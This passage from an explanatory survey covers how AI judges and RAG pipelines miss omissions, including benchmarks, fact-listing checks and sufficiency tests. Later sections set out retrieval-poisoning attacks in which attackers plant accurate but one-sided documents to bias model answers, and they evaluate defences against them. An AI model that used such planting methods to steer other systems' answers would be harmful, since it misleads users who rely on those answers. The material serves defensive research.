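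The share of errors that are omissions also depends on how reviewers count errors. In *One note in three*, a companion study of three commercial scribes, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) found that omissions made up only 23.1% of errors. They had told AI reviewers to reject any suspected error that the reviewers could reasonably defend. In a sample of the suspected errors, reviewers confirmed 9.3% under this strict instruction and 79.0% under a lenient one. The audits are therefore better evidence that omissions are common than of their exact share.

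These percentages do not apply to RAG, because a clinical note should record much more of its source than an answer to one question should. But a RAG model can also leave out an important fact that is in its input, as when a generator receives P2 and omits the kidney warning. A groundedness score would not detect the missing aspirin allergy either, since everything the note does say could be correct.

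Biro and colleagues suggest that omissions may be the hardest errors for doctors to notice, because finding one means remembering a detail that is not on the page. The doctor took part in the conversation and might remember it, but a patient who asks about M may never have seen the leaflet, and so wouldn't know that the kidney warning is missing.

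## Experiments on detecting omissions

An operator might use a language model as a judge, giving it both M's leaflet and the answer and telling it to look for omissions such as the missing kidney warning. In experiments, judges found added or altered content far more easily than omissions, even when told to look for omissions. They did better when they first listed the facts in the source and then looked for each one in the answer.

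### Finding removed lines

In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) tested a very simple form of the task. They gave models a document and a copy with about 10% of the lines or numbers removed, then asked what was missing. The documents were poems, number sequences and code changes from GitHub. The input averaged only about 5,000 tokens, and a short program could have found every gap by comparing the two texts.

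The best of the 14 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning turned on, had an average F1 of 71.2%. GPT-4o averaged 42.0%, and no model scored above 40% on the code changes.

For comparison, the researchers added lines about Harry Potter to the poems and code and asked three of the models to find them. All three scored about 99.5% on the poems and at least 86.2% on the code. When asked to find removed lines, the same models had scored 30 to 74% on the poems and 29 to 36% on the code. The researchers report an average drop of 56.9%. Subtler additions might have narrowed the gap, since a line about Harry Potter stands out in code.

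Fu and colleagues suggest that the attention mechanism causes models to miss removed lines, which, unlike added lines, leave nothing in the copy to attend to. They tested this by inserting the words "missing line" at every gap. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average rose from 66.9% to 83.3%, GPT-4.1 mini's from 35.5% to 52.1% and Llama 4 Maverick's from 40.2% to 62.1%. The result fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the markers also show the model where to look, which should help whatever the cause. An operator couldn't use this method, since placing the markers requires knowing where the gaps are.

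Models also did worse when fewer lines were missing, so they may struggle to notice when an answer lacks a single warning. Reasoning helped only modestly, raising Gemini's average from 63.6% to 71.2% and Claude's from 66.9% to 69.6% while using about 8,000 extra tokens per item.

Results for newer models are scarce. In June 2026, models from 2025 still held the top places on the leaderboard of AbsenceBench's website, *Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing*. Another leaderboard, Wizwand's *Omission Detection on AbsenceBench (val)*, lists May 2026 scores of 98.6% on poems, 100% on number sequences and 44.7% on code changes for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model. The entry's label mentions code, so the model probably wrote a program to compare the texts. That approach needs a copy that repeats the original word for word, but a RAG answer usually rewords its passages.

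### Notes with one planted error

Fox and colleagues tested judges on AI-written notes of medical consultations, which are closer to RAG answers. The judge reads the transcript and the note, much as a verifier reads the passages and the answer. The researchers work for Composo, which sells evaluation tools, and the main remedy they recommend is their own design. They have published the benchmark, prompts and most of the judgements, so others can check their results.

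The test needed notes that were complete except for one known fact. Notes written by clinicians were unsuitable. The researchers audited 98 from two public datasets, and every one differed from its transcript in a way that could affect the patient's care or understanding. Notes averaged 10.7 such differences in one dataset and 7.1 in the other.

They therefore had a language model list the facts in each transcript, had other models audit the list, and used the list to repair the note. To check the listing step, they ran it on consultations they had written themselves, and it recovered 646 of the 650 facts that the human authors had listed.

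For each of 500 pairs, they then copied a repaired note and introduced one error. The error is an omission in 298 pairs. In the other 202 it is a commission, meaning the flawed note adds or alters something. The main results use 495 of the pairs, including 293 omissions.

Removing a fact was difficult because 32% of the facts the researchers located appeared in more than one place in the same note. Their checks rejected 44% of attempts to remove a fact completely, mostly because a trace remained or the note no longer read naturally. The benchmark therefore also includes partial removals. Of its 293 notes, 150 contain no trace of the removed fact, 86 contain a fragment of it, and 57 still state it in full elsewhere.

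### Paired discrimination

Fox and colleagues' main measure, paired discrimination, is based on how a judge scores the flawed note and its repaired twin:

paired discrimination = (share of pairs where the flawed note scores lower) + ½ × (share of ties).

Paired discrimination is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect judge. One judge scored the flawed note lower in 27% of the omission pairs and gave both notes the same score in 63%. With ties counted as half, its paired discrimination was 0.27 + ½ × 0.63 = 0.585, not far above chance.

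Paired discrimination is an upper limit on how well a judge can do in practice, because a hospital has only the original note and no repaired version to compare it with. Suppose a judge scores one note 9 when it is complete and 8 when a fact is missing, and scores another note 7 and 6. Its paired discrimination is a perfect 1, but a threshold that flags the incomplete note scored 8 also flags the complete note scored 7. The practical test is whether a judge flags notes with omissions more often than complete ones, at a false-alarm rate that users would tolerate. Fox and colleagues set that limit at 10%.

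### Eight ways of asking

The researchers used eight judge designs, all with the same GPT-family model. The designs differed in whether the judge checked only faithfulness to the transcript or also completeness, whether it gave a yes-or-no answer or a score from 0 to 10, and whether it answered once or eight times with the results combined.

| Checks | Answer | Times asked | Paired, commissions | Paired, omissions | Notes with omissions flagged | Complete notes flagged |
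|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Yes/no | 1 | 0.875 | 0.500 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Faithfulness | Yes/no | 8 | 0.904 | 0.509 | 9.6% | 7.4% |
| Faithfulness | Score | 1 | 0.911 | 0.549 | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Faithfulness | Score | 8 | 0.944 | 0.582 | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| Both | Yes/no | 1 | 0.792 | 0.539 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Both | Yes/no | 8 | 0.869 | 0.591 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Both | Score | 1 | 0.895 | 0.585 | 4.7% | 5.7% |
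| Both | Score | 8 | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

The four faithfulness judges resemble grounding checks, so their poor results on omissions are unsurprising. The other four were instructed to look for missing information but did little better. The best of them flagged 8.3% of notes with omissions and 6.5% of complete notes, a difference that could be due to chance. The two yes/no judges that checked completeness caught over 40% of the omissions but also flagged nearly a third of the complete notes.

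The commission pairs came from an earlier version of the benchmark, which might have made the comparison unfair. But when the researchers used only the newly built omission pairs, the gap for the best judge widened from 0.305 to 0.329. They also tested this judge on a separate dataset of physician-labelled errors, where it scored 0.827. That dataset contains no omissions, so the omission results have no comparable outside check.

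In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap outside medicine. They planted errors in lists of acceptable answers and had language models review the lists. The models' detection rate minus their false-alarm rate on correct lists was 30 percentage points for wrongly included answers and 9 for missing ones. The 9-point figure could be due to chance.

### Why the usual fixes failed

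Asking about completeness as well as faithfulness raised paired discrimination on omissions by 0.052 on average. Using scores instead of yes/no answers added 0.053, and asking eight times added 0.036. But asking about completeness raised both detection and false alarms, while using scores lowered both. These changes mainly affected how often the judge flagged notes, without making it much better at distinguishing notes with omissions from notes without them.

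Rewording the prompt had a similarly small effect. Composo's own judge had an instruction not to treat omissions as errors. Deleting it lowered paired discrimination from 0.518 to 0.505. Adding an instruction to report omissions raised it to 0.556 and roughly doubled detection, from 13.1% to 25.6%, with no increase in false alarms. This was the only rewording in the study that helped without a drawback, but the judge still flagged 12.1% of complete notes, above the 10% limit.

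Fox and colleagues also tried improving prompts automatically with GEPA, which runs a prompt on examples, has a language model study the mistakes and write a new version, and keeps the new version if it scores better. A rewritten prompt for the best of the eight judges passed its selection test but gained only 0.004 on 47 unseen consultations. A rewritten prompt for checking individual facts scored 5.2 percentage points higher than the original on the 20 consultations used for selection, but 2.3 points lower on the unseen ones. The selection test used too few consultations to distinguish a real improvement from luck.

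The researchers' explanation resembles the one from AbsenceBench. An omission leaves no text in the note for a judge to point to, as it could with an invented symptom, and firmer or repeated prompts don't change that.

Part of the failure came from the test settings. The eight judges had to answer without reasoning and in at most 1,024 tokens, limits the researchers chose to reflect the budgets of deployed systems. When they let one of the completeness judges reason at length, its paired discrimination on omissions in the unseen consultations rose from 0.570 to 0.670. Its results on commissions also improved, so the gap between the two remained.

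### A second model family and human reviewers

Fox and colleagues repeated two of the designs with a Gemini model. It scored 0.951 and 0.961 on commissions, and 0.551 and 0.683 on omissions. The better design flagged about 20% of notes with omissions and at most 3.6% of complete notes. None of the eight GPT designs came close to this. The Gemini model always reasons before it answers, so the improvement may come from the reasoning rather than the model family. A judge's performance on single notes depends on the model and its settings, but the gap between commissions and omissions appeared in both families.

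Physicians may not miss omissions more often than other errors. In an earlier study cited by Fox and colleagues, physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught about a quarter to a third of the planted omissions and a similar share of other errors. The comparison is only suggestive, because the task and documents were different and Fox and colleagues did not test physicians on their own benchmark.

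### Listing the facts and checking each one

A grounding check takes each claim in the answer and looks for it in the source. The remedy that worked best for Fox and colleagues goes the other way, taking each fact in the source and looking for it in the answer. Their system has five steps:

1. A model lists the important facts in the transcript without seeing the note. The average was about 39 facts.
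2. A second model removes unsupported and duplicate facts and grades the rest as critical, supporting or peripheral.
3. The judge decides for each fact whether the note contains it fully, partly or not at all.
4. The system looks again for any fact that the judge marked as absent.
5. It flags the note if a critical fact is still absent.

For M, the list would contain the dose, the kidney warning and the advice about food. If the answer is "Adults take 10 mg of M a day, with food", the judge only has to check whether it states that people with kidney disease must not take M, rather than work out what might be missing. The system would then flag the answer and name the missing warning.

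The second successful method came from GEPA. An early search had produced a prompt that told the judge to list the facts in the transcript and check each one, but the 1,024-token limit was too small for this. With a high reasoning setting and up to 12,000 tokens, the judge gave nearly all complete notes 10 out of 10, so the researchers flagged any note that scored below 10 in at least two of three runs.

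| | Five-step system | Single prompt with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with omissions flagged | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| Notes with critical omissions flagged | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| Complete notes flagged | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Reported cost per note | $0.45 | $0.046 |
| What the user gets | The missing fact and its importance | A score |

Both methods are far better than the original eight judges but still miss most omissions. The single prompt catches more, while the five-step system raises fewer false alarms and saves the reviewer from searching the whole transcript for the problem.

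A further experiment suggests that giving a separate verdict on each fact matters more than having the list of facts. When the researchers gave an ordinary judge the list but still asked for one overall score, its paired discrimination on omissions rose from 0.570 to 0.634. A simpler version of the five-step system, which gave a separate verdict on each fact, reached 0.786.

Averaging those verdicts loses much of the benefit. In a list of 38 facts, one missing fact lowers the average by only 1/38, or 2.6 percentage points. At a false-alarm rate of 2.1%, a threshold on the average caught 7.6% of omissions in the unseen consultations, while the rule about critical facts caught 20.6% using the same verdicts.

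The researchers built the benchmark by listing facts, as the system does, which may have given the system an advantage. They respond that a simple recipe with different prompts, which used the judge model to list the facts, did about as well in paired discrimination. They also had a physician review ten notes on which the system and the best of the eight judges disagreed. The physician did not know which had given which verdict, and sided with the system every time. The small sample and the physician's role as the study's lead author weaken this evidence.

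The false-alarm rates rose on real notes from commercial AI scribes. At the original settings, the five-step system flagged 51.7% of notes with a verified omission and 22.4% of notes in which an earlier review had found no errors. The single prompt flagged 85.1% and 44.2%, respectively. Some of these false alarms may be real omissions that the review missed. After the researchers adjusted its threshold on the real notes, the single prompt flagged 32.2% of notes with omissions, with a false-alarm rate of 5.2%. An operator would also need to adjust the threshold on its own data.

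A hospital would need to run a grounding check as well as a fact-listing check. An invented symptom does not cause any listed fact to be missing, so the average verdict of the five-step system scored only 0.661 on commissions, below all eight original judges.

The list can also be incomplete. Chen and colleagues gave models 15 words and a rule, such as containing a double letter. Depending on their size, models from the Qwen2.5 family had an F1 of 0.60 to 0.77 when judging one word at a time, but only 0.26 to 0.48 when listing all the words that fitted. Reasoning nearly eliminated a similar gap for GPT-5.1. Fox and colleagues recovered 646 of 650 facts, which suggests that listing can work well on transcripts, at least with auditing. But in a RAG system, even a perfect list of the facts in the retrieved passages would lack the kidney warning if the retriever had missed P2.

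### A fact stated elsewhere in the note

Both methods failed when a fact was missing from its proper place but still mentioned elsewhere in the note. In one of the study's examples, a finding is missing from the examination section, but the doctor's conclusion still refers to it. The five-step system flagged none of the 57 notes of this kind. The single prompt flagged four (7.0%), about the same as its false-alarm rate on complete notes.

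A reader can still find the fact by reading the whole note, so it is debatable whether these notes need flagging. Fox and colleagues reply that finding it usually does require reading the whole note, because the surviving statement was under a different heading in 55 of the benchmark's 61 pairs of this kind, a few of which were outside the main evaluation. A doctor who checks the allergy section before prescribing may not see an allergy mentioned only in the treatment plan.

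A check for whether a fact appears anywhere in a note correctly finds it here, but doesn't detect that it is missing from the section where it belongs. The researchers suggest checking each section separately, though they have not tested this. The same problem could arise in a long answer about M. If a section headed "Who should not take M" omitted kidney disease but a later paragraph on side effects mentioned it, a patient who read only the first section would miss the warning.

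### Where the list of required facts comes from

Every measure of completeness needs some standard for what an answer should contain. The simplest is a number. Dejl, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation*, describe an earlier measure that scores an answer with S supported facts as

min(S / K, 1),

where K is the number of facts that a complete answer should have. If K is 3, an answer with M's dose, the advice about food and the colour of the tablets gets full marks without the kidney warning. Finding a particular omission requires a list of particular facts.

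The list can come from a reference answer, as in Kim and colleagues' study, where experts' answers supplied the must-have statements. The context recall score in the evaluation tool RAGAS typically also relies on a reference answer, according to Kazemi, Saad and colleagues (2026) in *A Multi-Layer Reference-Free Completeness Framework for Retrieval Tuning in ESG KPI Extraction*. Context recall tests whether the retrieved passages contain what the reference answer needs, not whether the generator's answer is complete. It could therefore reveal that the retriever missed P2, but not that the generator had P2 and left it out of the answer. Reference answers are also expensive to write, and the test can't check for any fact that the expert forgot.

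Researchers can also get the facts an answer should include from documents, which requires less work. TREC, a long-running series of evaluations of search systems, uses lists of important facts called nuggets. AutoNuggetizer, a system by Ronak Pradeep and colleagues, automates the process by having a language model extract nuggets from relevant documents and check which ones an answer contains. Dejl and colleagues note that it uses a fixed number of nuggets per question, although some questions need more facts than others.

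Their own measures let the number vary. They start with a set of texts assumed to contain everything important, extract the facts relevant to the question, and calculate the share that the answer covers. They compared three ways of doing this and checked 50 outputs of each by hand:

| Method | How it finds missing facts | Outputs without errors |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | Splits the texts and the answer into single statements and tests which ones entail which | 48% |
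| Questions | Writes questions about the texts, then answers them from the texts and from the answer | 66% |
| End to end | Gives one model everything and asks which facts the answer covers and which it omits | 88% |

The end-to-end method succeeded with a single prompt, which seems to conflict with Fox and colleagues' results. But the prompt asks the model to list covered and missing facts rather than give an overall verdict, so it resembles the remedy more than the eight judges that failed. The tests also differed. Many of the incomplete answers in the end-to-end method's test gave only one side of a contradiction between the texts, which may be easier to spot than one fact missing out of 38. On a second dataset with longer texts, the method sometimes failed to match facts the answer worded differently.

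The choice of method also affects the score. On 500 questions from an internet forum, the most complete model, gpt-oss-120b, covered 71% of the required facts according to the question method and 83% according to the end-to-end method. Dejl and colleagues think the scores differ because the question method divided the texts into more facts. A completeness score therefore has little meaning without the list of facts used to calculate it.

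A list of required facts drawn from documents also repeats any errors in them. If someone has changed M's dose in P1 to 40 mg, an answer that correctly gives 10 mg counts as missing a required fact. Dejl and colleagues acknowledge that their measures can penalise a model for leaving out misinformation. Similarly, a list drawn from one-sided sources will not contain what those sources leave out.

Kazemi and colleagues look for omissions without reference answers or fact lists. Their system extracts figures from companies' sustainability reports by asking the same 29 questions about each report. To estimate which answers a report contains, they ran the system with 16 retrieval settings and assumed that an answer was there if at least half of the settings produced one. This makes it easy to compare settings across 300 reports, but the method counts invented figures as answers and doesn't register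 an omission when most settings miss the same figure. Kazemi and colleagues state that the framework measures completeness of output, not factual accuracy.

### Who decides which facts matter

Each of these lists depends on somebody's judgement of importance. The two models whose agreement Fox and colleagues put at only 0.18 were generations of the same family. They graded 171 details from consultations as critical, supporting or peripheral, and their grades matched for 66% of the details, but much of that would have happened by chance. The 0.18 is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this:

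κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 0.18 implies that chance alone would have produced about 59% agreement. The disagreements were mostly in one direction. Of 52 details that one model graded as supporting, the other graded 37 as critical.

The researchers then wrote grading rules. An error is critical if it might lead a doctor to act differently or remove a safeguard, such as an allergy warning. It is supporting if it only weakens the note as a record, and peripheral otherwise. With these rules, kappa was 0.66 for two models from different families, and 0.50 to 0.56 on a comparison closer to the original one.

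More agreement does not mean that the grades are right. The rules also made the models stricter, with one grading 64% of a set of details as critical, up from 51%. A clinician from outside the study used the rules to grade 12 errors in real notes, matching the models on nine and grading the other three one level lower. In a similar test on 20 errors, the lead author matched the models on 16 and graded the other four higher.

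The lead author also reviewed ten facts whose absence had caused the five-step system to flag a note. Without seeing the system's grades, he rated only one as critical at first, and six after reconsidering them with more context. He considered all ten clinically important. If the system also flagged notes for missing supporting facts, it would catch 59.0% of notes with omissions but flag 35.7% of complete notes. The system's usefulness therefore depends heavily on which facts count as critical and which as supporting.

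These rules are based on what matters to the next doctor who reads a note, which may not be what matters to a patient asking about M. A hospital could instead have its pharmacists decide in advance what an answer to each common type of question must include. For questions about how to take a medicine, the list might be the dose, who must not take it, and whether to take it with food. The judge would then check the answer for each item on the list. For questions the pharmacists did not foresee, a model would still have to decide what matters.

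## Sources that are true but incomplete

Listing the facts in the retrieved passages can't reveal an omission if the retriever missed the passage containing the omitted fact. Suppose the retriever returns P1 and P3 for the patient's question about medicine M but misses P2, the kidney warning. The generator writes, "Adults take 10 mg of M a day [P1], with food [P3]." Both passages are true, and together they support everything in the answer. The answer also includes every fact they contain, so the list doesn't reveal that the kidney warning is missing.

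### Why a check against the passages finds nothing missing

Measured against the passages, this answer has a completeness of 2/2 rather than 2/3. No improvement to the verifier can reveal the missing fact, as a comparison of two hospitals shows:

- In hospital A, M is safe for people with kidney disease, so the leaflet contains no warning. The retriever returns P1 and P3.
- In hospital B, M is dangerous for them and the leaflet contains P2. The retriever misses it and returns P1 and P3.

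The question, passages and answer are the same in both hospitals. A check that uses only these three must therefore treat both cases alike, although the answer is complete in hospital A and dangerously incomplete in hospital B.

To tell the hospitals apart, the check needs a reference that does not depend on the original search:

| Outside reference | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| A new search for who should not take M | P2, if the knowledge base contains it |
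| The whole leaflet | Any section that the retriever missed |
| A medicines guide from outside the knowledge base | The warning, even if no document in the knowledge base has it |
| The pharmacists' list of required items | That no passage covers who must not take M |

The pharmacists' list is the same in both hospitals, so it can't show whether a warning exists. It does specify what the system should look for, which the passages alone would not.

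### Evidence that the search misses

The retriever gives no sign that it has missed something. Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026), in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, contrast the retriever with a web cache, which reports a miss when it doesn't have the requested page. A similarity search always returns its top passages, even if the answer is nowhere in the collection.

Sometimes the retriever could find the evidence, but the system never searches for it. *Beyond Retrieval Failure* (2026) distinguishes this from cases where the retriever cannot find the evidence. In its experiments, a search agent kept a register of the sub-questions it had not yet resolved, while the retriever and documents stayed the same. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that need facts from several passages, failures due to missing evidence fell from 382 to 234 with one embedding model and from 383 to 274 with another. However,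 with the register, the agent more often settled a sub-question too early or declined to answer.

Such a register helps only with sub-questions the agent thinks of. The question "How should an adult take M?" does not mention kidneys, so the agent could resolve the dose and the advice about food, then stop. *Weaver* (2026), which describes a system that searches a user's stored memories, warns that having nothing left to look up "is not a certificate of completion".

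Finding the missing evidence can make answers much more accurate. *From Relevant Memories to Sufficient Evidence* (2026), which also studied agents' memories rather than documents, tested a method that assembles evidence for each question. The method found all the supporting evidence for 93.5% of questions, compared with 68.8% for ordinary retrieval. Accuracy rose by 2.1 percentage points where ordinary retrieval had already found all the evidence, by 22.0 points where it had found part of it, and by 47.5 points where it had found none.

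### Testing whether the evidence is sufficient

A system can test whether its passages are sufficient before it answers. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) define context C as sufficient for a question Q if there is some answer A′ that is plausible given the information in C. This test can be run without knowing A′ in advance, whereas a grounding check requires a finished answer.

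In one of their examples, the question is which country Ali lives in. The context "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient. Given the definition of sufficient context and one example, Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly classified 93% of 115 difficult cases as sufficient or insufficient.

A separate test is useful because generators often answer even when the documents are insufficient. In Joren and colleagues' experiments, Gemini 1.5 Pro declined every question when it had no documents but only 18.6% when it had some. Chen and colleagues told 12 small and medium-sized open models to reply "unanswerable" if the documents lacked the answer, but the models still answered 40.0% to 99.3% of the questions with insufficient evidence.

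Refusing every question with insufficient context would lose some correct answers. The leading models that Joren and colleagues tested still answered 35 to 62% of these questions correctly, mostly because their training had supplied the answer or the missing information. The researchers therefore combined the sufficiency test with the model's confidence in its answer. Among the questions the models answered, this raised the share of correct answers by 2 to 10%.

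Chen and colleagues built a faster test, RINSE, which takes a median of 36.5 milliseconds. It adds three scores. The first measures whether the passages cover each part of the question, and the second measures whether any passage contains a likely answer. The third comes from a small language model that processes the passages together.

Paired discrimination measures how well a method distinguishes sufficient from insufficient evidence, and guessing scores 0.5. RINSE averaged 0.837 on six datasets, against 0.784 for the commercial model GPT-6 Luna. On invented news stories with a needed article missing, RINSE scored 0.773 and GPT-6 Luna scored 0.676. Four methods that judged the evidence from a generated answer scored 0.503 to 0.520.

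Some of RINSE's success may come from clues other than whether the evidence is sufficient. On the IIRC dataset, counting the passages scored 0.891 and RINSE scored 0.926, but RINSE scored only 0.773 on pairs with equal numbers of passages. When the researchers used RINSE to decide whether the 12 models should answer, the models answered less often on insufficient evidence (51.1%, down from 63.6%), but also less often on sufficient evidence (78.3%, down from 86.1%).

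*SURE-RAG* (Qiu, Han and Huang, 2026) describes a system that tests the evidence after the generator has drafted an answer. It classifies the evidence as supporting the draft, refuting it or being insufficient, and answers only if the evidence supports the draft. The researchers treat sufficiency as a property of the whole set of passages. If a claim depends on two facts, a passage that supports one of them can produce a high score even though the other is missing. Averaging the scores lets irrelevant passages dilute a clear refutation.

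SURE-RAG therefore compares the answer with each passage, then gives a classifier a summary of the results, including the strongest support, the strongest refutation and the amount of disagreement. On questions that required several facts, its F1 averaged 0.895 across the three labels, compared with 0.652 for averaging the passage scores and 0.728 for a GPT-4o judge tested on a sample. SURE-RAG always rated the complete evidence as more supportive than the same evidence with a required fact removed.

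The test questions had short answers, and the researchers constructed the gaps themselves. On HaluBench, a collection of more natural errors, SURE-RAG scored an F1 of only 0.334 at detecting unsafe answers, compared with 0.739 for GPT-4o. Qiu and colleagues conclude that the two tasks are distinct. They have not tested SURE-RAG on long answers with many claims.

What these tests detect depends on what the question asks. Suppose the retriever returns only P1 and P3:

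| Question | Are P1 and P3 sufficient? | What a perfect sufficiency test does |
|---|---|---|
| Can someone with kidney disease take M? | No | Reports a gap |
| How should an adult take M? | Yes, for a plausible answer | Reports no gap |

Only the first question mentions the missing information. P1 and P3 provide a plausible, well-supported answer to the second. A stricter definition of sufficiency could require everything the patient needs to know, but applying it would take the same outside list of required facts. Joren and colleagues also deliberately allow a sufficient context to contain a wrong answer, so a leaflet with an altered dose can pass.

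### True documents that favour one side

An attacker can keep useful evidence out of the prompt without writing anything false. Suppose someone asks whether M is safe, and the generator receives five passages. The attacker publishes several accurate accounts of a trial that excluded people with kidney disease and found no serious reactions to M. If these accounts fill all five places, they push P2 out of the prompt. The answer may still be true, grounded and complete relative to the passages.

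*Epistemic Bias Injection* (Wu and Saxena, 2025) studies this kind of attack on open-ended questions. The attacker can add documents to a public source but can't change existing ones or see the knowledge base. A language model writes eight passages with different views on a question, and software picks the one with the most extreme stance. The model then writes ten more passages that take the same side, with instructions to keep to the facts.

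To measure stance, the researchers turn the eight passages into embeddings and find the direction u in which they differ most. The polarization score of a passage d with embedding E(d) is

PS(d) = u · E(d).

Because the passages share a topic, the researchers expect them to differ mainly in which side they take. On 350 passages, the scores had an average rank correlation of 0.91 with GPT-5.2's ratings of how strongly each passage supported or opposed a proposition.

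In a test of the attack on 452 controversial questions, the planted passages displaced genuine ones and moved the answers towards the attacker's chosen side. The shifts were similar for Llama-3-8B, GPT-4.1 and a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. They occurred despite a prompt telling all three models to think critically about the passages.

An automatic fact-checker would not have helped either. It could not reach a verdict on about 70% of the sentences. Among the rest, it found support for 73 to 79% of those in the planted passages but only 63% of those in the genuine ones, so a filter based on these results would tend to remove genuine passages first. But the fact-checker rejected so many genuine sentences that its results are weak evidence that the planted ones were true.

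Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Factual Yet One-Sided*, checked the truth of their planted documents more carefully. Two people examined 252 of the 588 documents. After discussing their disagreements, they concluded that the supplied sources supported every checkable claim in these documents and that each of these documents clearly took one side.

The experiment covered 210 questions on 42 controversial topics, such as whether pharmacies should sell birth control without a prescription. For each topic, the researchers planted two to seven documents, all on the same side. Another model classified each answer as in favour (+1), neutral (0) or against (−1), and the stance score was the average of these values.

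Even the smallest number of planted documents shifted Claude Opus 4.8's answers, and more documents shifted them further. With seven per topic, the score was +0.373 when the documents were in favour and −0.325 when they were against, compared with +0.043 when the researchers planted none. The answers of four models from other companies also shifted in the intended direction, with scores of +0.318 to +0.495 for documents in favour and −0.095 to −0.424 for documents against.

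The whole knowledge base had more than 50,000 documents, but seven documents made up an average of 18.9% of those arguing for or against a position on the same topic. An attacker would therefore need far more documents on a subject with a large literature. The prompt may also have increased the effect, since it told the models to answer directly from the documents and not to call them insufficient.

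A truth filter accepts the planted documents because each one matches the facts, and a grounding check accepts the answer because the documents support each claim. Using both would establish that the claims are true and supported, but neither method examines the choice of documents, which is the source of the bias.

To detect that bias, a system has to compare the chosen documents with others it could have chosen. *Differential Bias* (2022), a study of one-sided arguments, similarly argues that one can't decide whether a text is one-sided by examining it alone, only whether it is more one-sided than another text.

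### Controlling the mix of passages

Yang and colleagues propose software that runs between the retriever and the generator and makes this comparison. A small classifier, adapted from an entailment model, labels the top 20 passages as supporting, opposing or neutral. The software then selects the two highest-ranked supporting passages, the two highest-ranked opposing ones and one neutral one. If a group is short, it searches as far as the fiftieth passage, then fills any places still empty by rank.

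The software also adds an instruction that the documents may be unbalanced and that the generator should weigh the strongest evidence on each side. The table shows Claude Opus 4.8's stance scores with seven planted documents per topic.

| Defence | Planted documents in favour | Planted documents against |
|---|---|---|
| None | +0.373 | −0.325 |
| Instruction only | +0.256 | −0.291 |
| Fixed mix only | +0.153 | +0.038 |
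| Fixed mix and instruction | +0.024 | +0.019 |

The fixed mix had most of the effect, because an instruction can't supply arguments that are missing from the prompt. Removing planted documents mattered less. Another method selected passages for variety, though varied passages can still all argue for the same side. It let through slightly fewer planted documents than the fixed mix, but the score was still −0.148 when the planted documents were on the "against" side.

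An average score near zero doesn't mean that every answer was balanced, since one-sided answers in opposite directions could also average zero. The researchers' test without planted documents gives some evidence about individual answers. GPT-5.4 rated how well each answer covered the relevant arguments, and the average rating rose from 4.0 to 4.5 out of 5 with the defence. Ratings for accuracy and for support from the sources barely changed.

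The classifier also makes mistakes. For one question about electronic voting machines, it labelled two supporting documents as opposing because they harshly criticised online voting. The generator received four supporting documents and no opposing ones, and the number of planted documents rose from three to four.

Wu and Saxena's defence, BiasDef, is meant to restore the mix of stances that would have existed without the attack. They assume that planted passages are unusually similar to the question and differ in stance from the rest. BiasDef finds the similarity level above which the mix of stances changes most, then removes every passage above it. Across the models and datasets tested, this reduced the shift in answers by a factor of 2.5 to 8.6.

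BiasDef also discards useful passages. When nobody had planted anything, it lowered the score for retrieving relevant passages from 0.64 to 0.56. Because the researchers define bias as a shift from the original mix, a knowledge base that was one-sided from the start has no bias by this measure.

Even a balanced set of documents doesn't ensure a balanced answer. In *Can RAG-Based QA Stay Neutral?*, Lai, Zou and colleagues (2026) gave models three news articles on the same event, from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. They looked for facts that appeared in only one article and whose selection might sway readers. Across eight models, such facts made up 8 to 12% of the facts in the answers, and newer or larger models did not consistently do better. The bias labels are uncertain because human annotators agreed only moderately on which facts were biased. No single model showed a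 statistically clear difference between right-leaning and centrist bias.

Attempts to train the bias away mostly made the answers less informative. With one training method, the share of biased facts in Qwen2-7B's answers fell from 10.0% to 2.4%, but the answers' coverage of the other facts also fell, from 54.0% to 20.6%.

### When equal treatment misleads

Giving both sides equal space can misrepresent a question when the evidence strongly favors one side. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) defines this false balance as presenting opposing views as equally credible despite a clear consensus or evidence for one side. *Experiments in News Bias Detection with Pre-Trained Neural Transformers* (2024) notes that research on climate change coverage has found that false balance can influence what people believe.

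Suppose 18 of the top 20 passages report that M harms people with kidney disease, and two describe small studies that found no harm. The fixed mix would select two from each side, plus a neutral passage if it found one further down. The two small studies would go from 10% of the retrieved passages to half of the selected passages that take a side. The instruction to weigh the strongest evidence might reduce this distortion, but the generator's input would not show that the software had left out 16 passages reporting harm.

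An attacker could exploit this rule too. The software reserves two places for the minority side, so two misleading passages would reach the generator if they ranked highest on that side. Without the rule, they would have to outrank most of the genuine passages.

Yang and colleagues tested only questions without a widely accepted answer, so their results do not show how the fixed mix performs when the evidence is lopsided. Their software doesn't check whether a question has a widely accepted answer. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* uses a narrower standard, counting uneven coverage as bias only where several legitimate viewpoints exist and the user hasn't asked for one side. This avoids false balance in principle, but someone still has to decide which viewpoints are legitimate.

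That decision can be difficult. Wu and Saxena argue that one-sided attacks work less well where there is a strong factual consensus, because few true passages depart far from it. They give the effectiveness of well-established medical treatments as an example, but list vaccine safety among the genuinely contested questions. Yet in their HPV vaccine example, the answer before the attack describes a safety record established by extensive trials, and the attack makes that record sound doubtful. A few true reports of possible side effects can mislead people even when the overall evidence is clear.

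The objection is therefore a strong reason not to use a fixed mix for every question, but it doesn't rule one out for disputes about values or policy. For questions of fact, the mix should reflect the strength of the evidence, which the number of retrieved passages does not measure. If the question is whether M is safe for people with kidney disease, a hospital would do better to give the generator the regulator's review of all the trials than two passages from each side.
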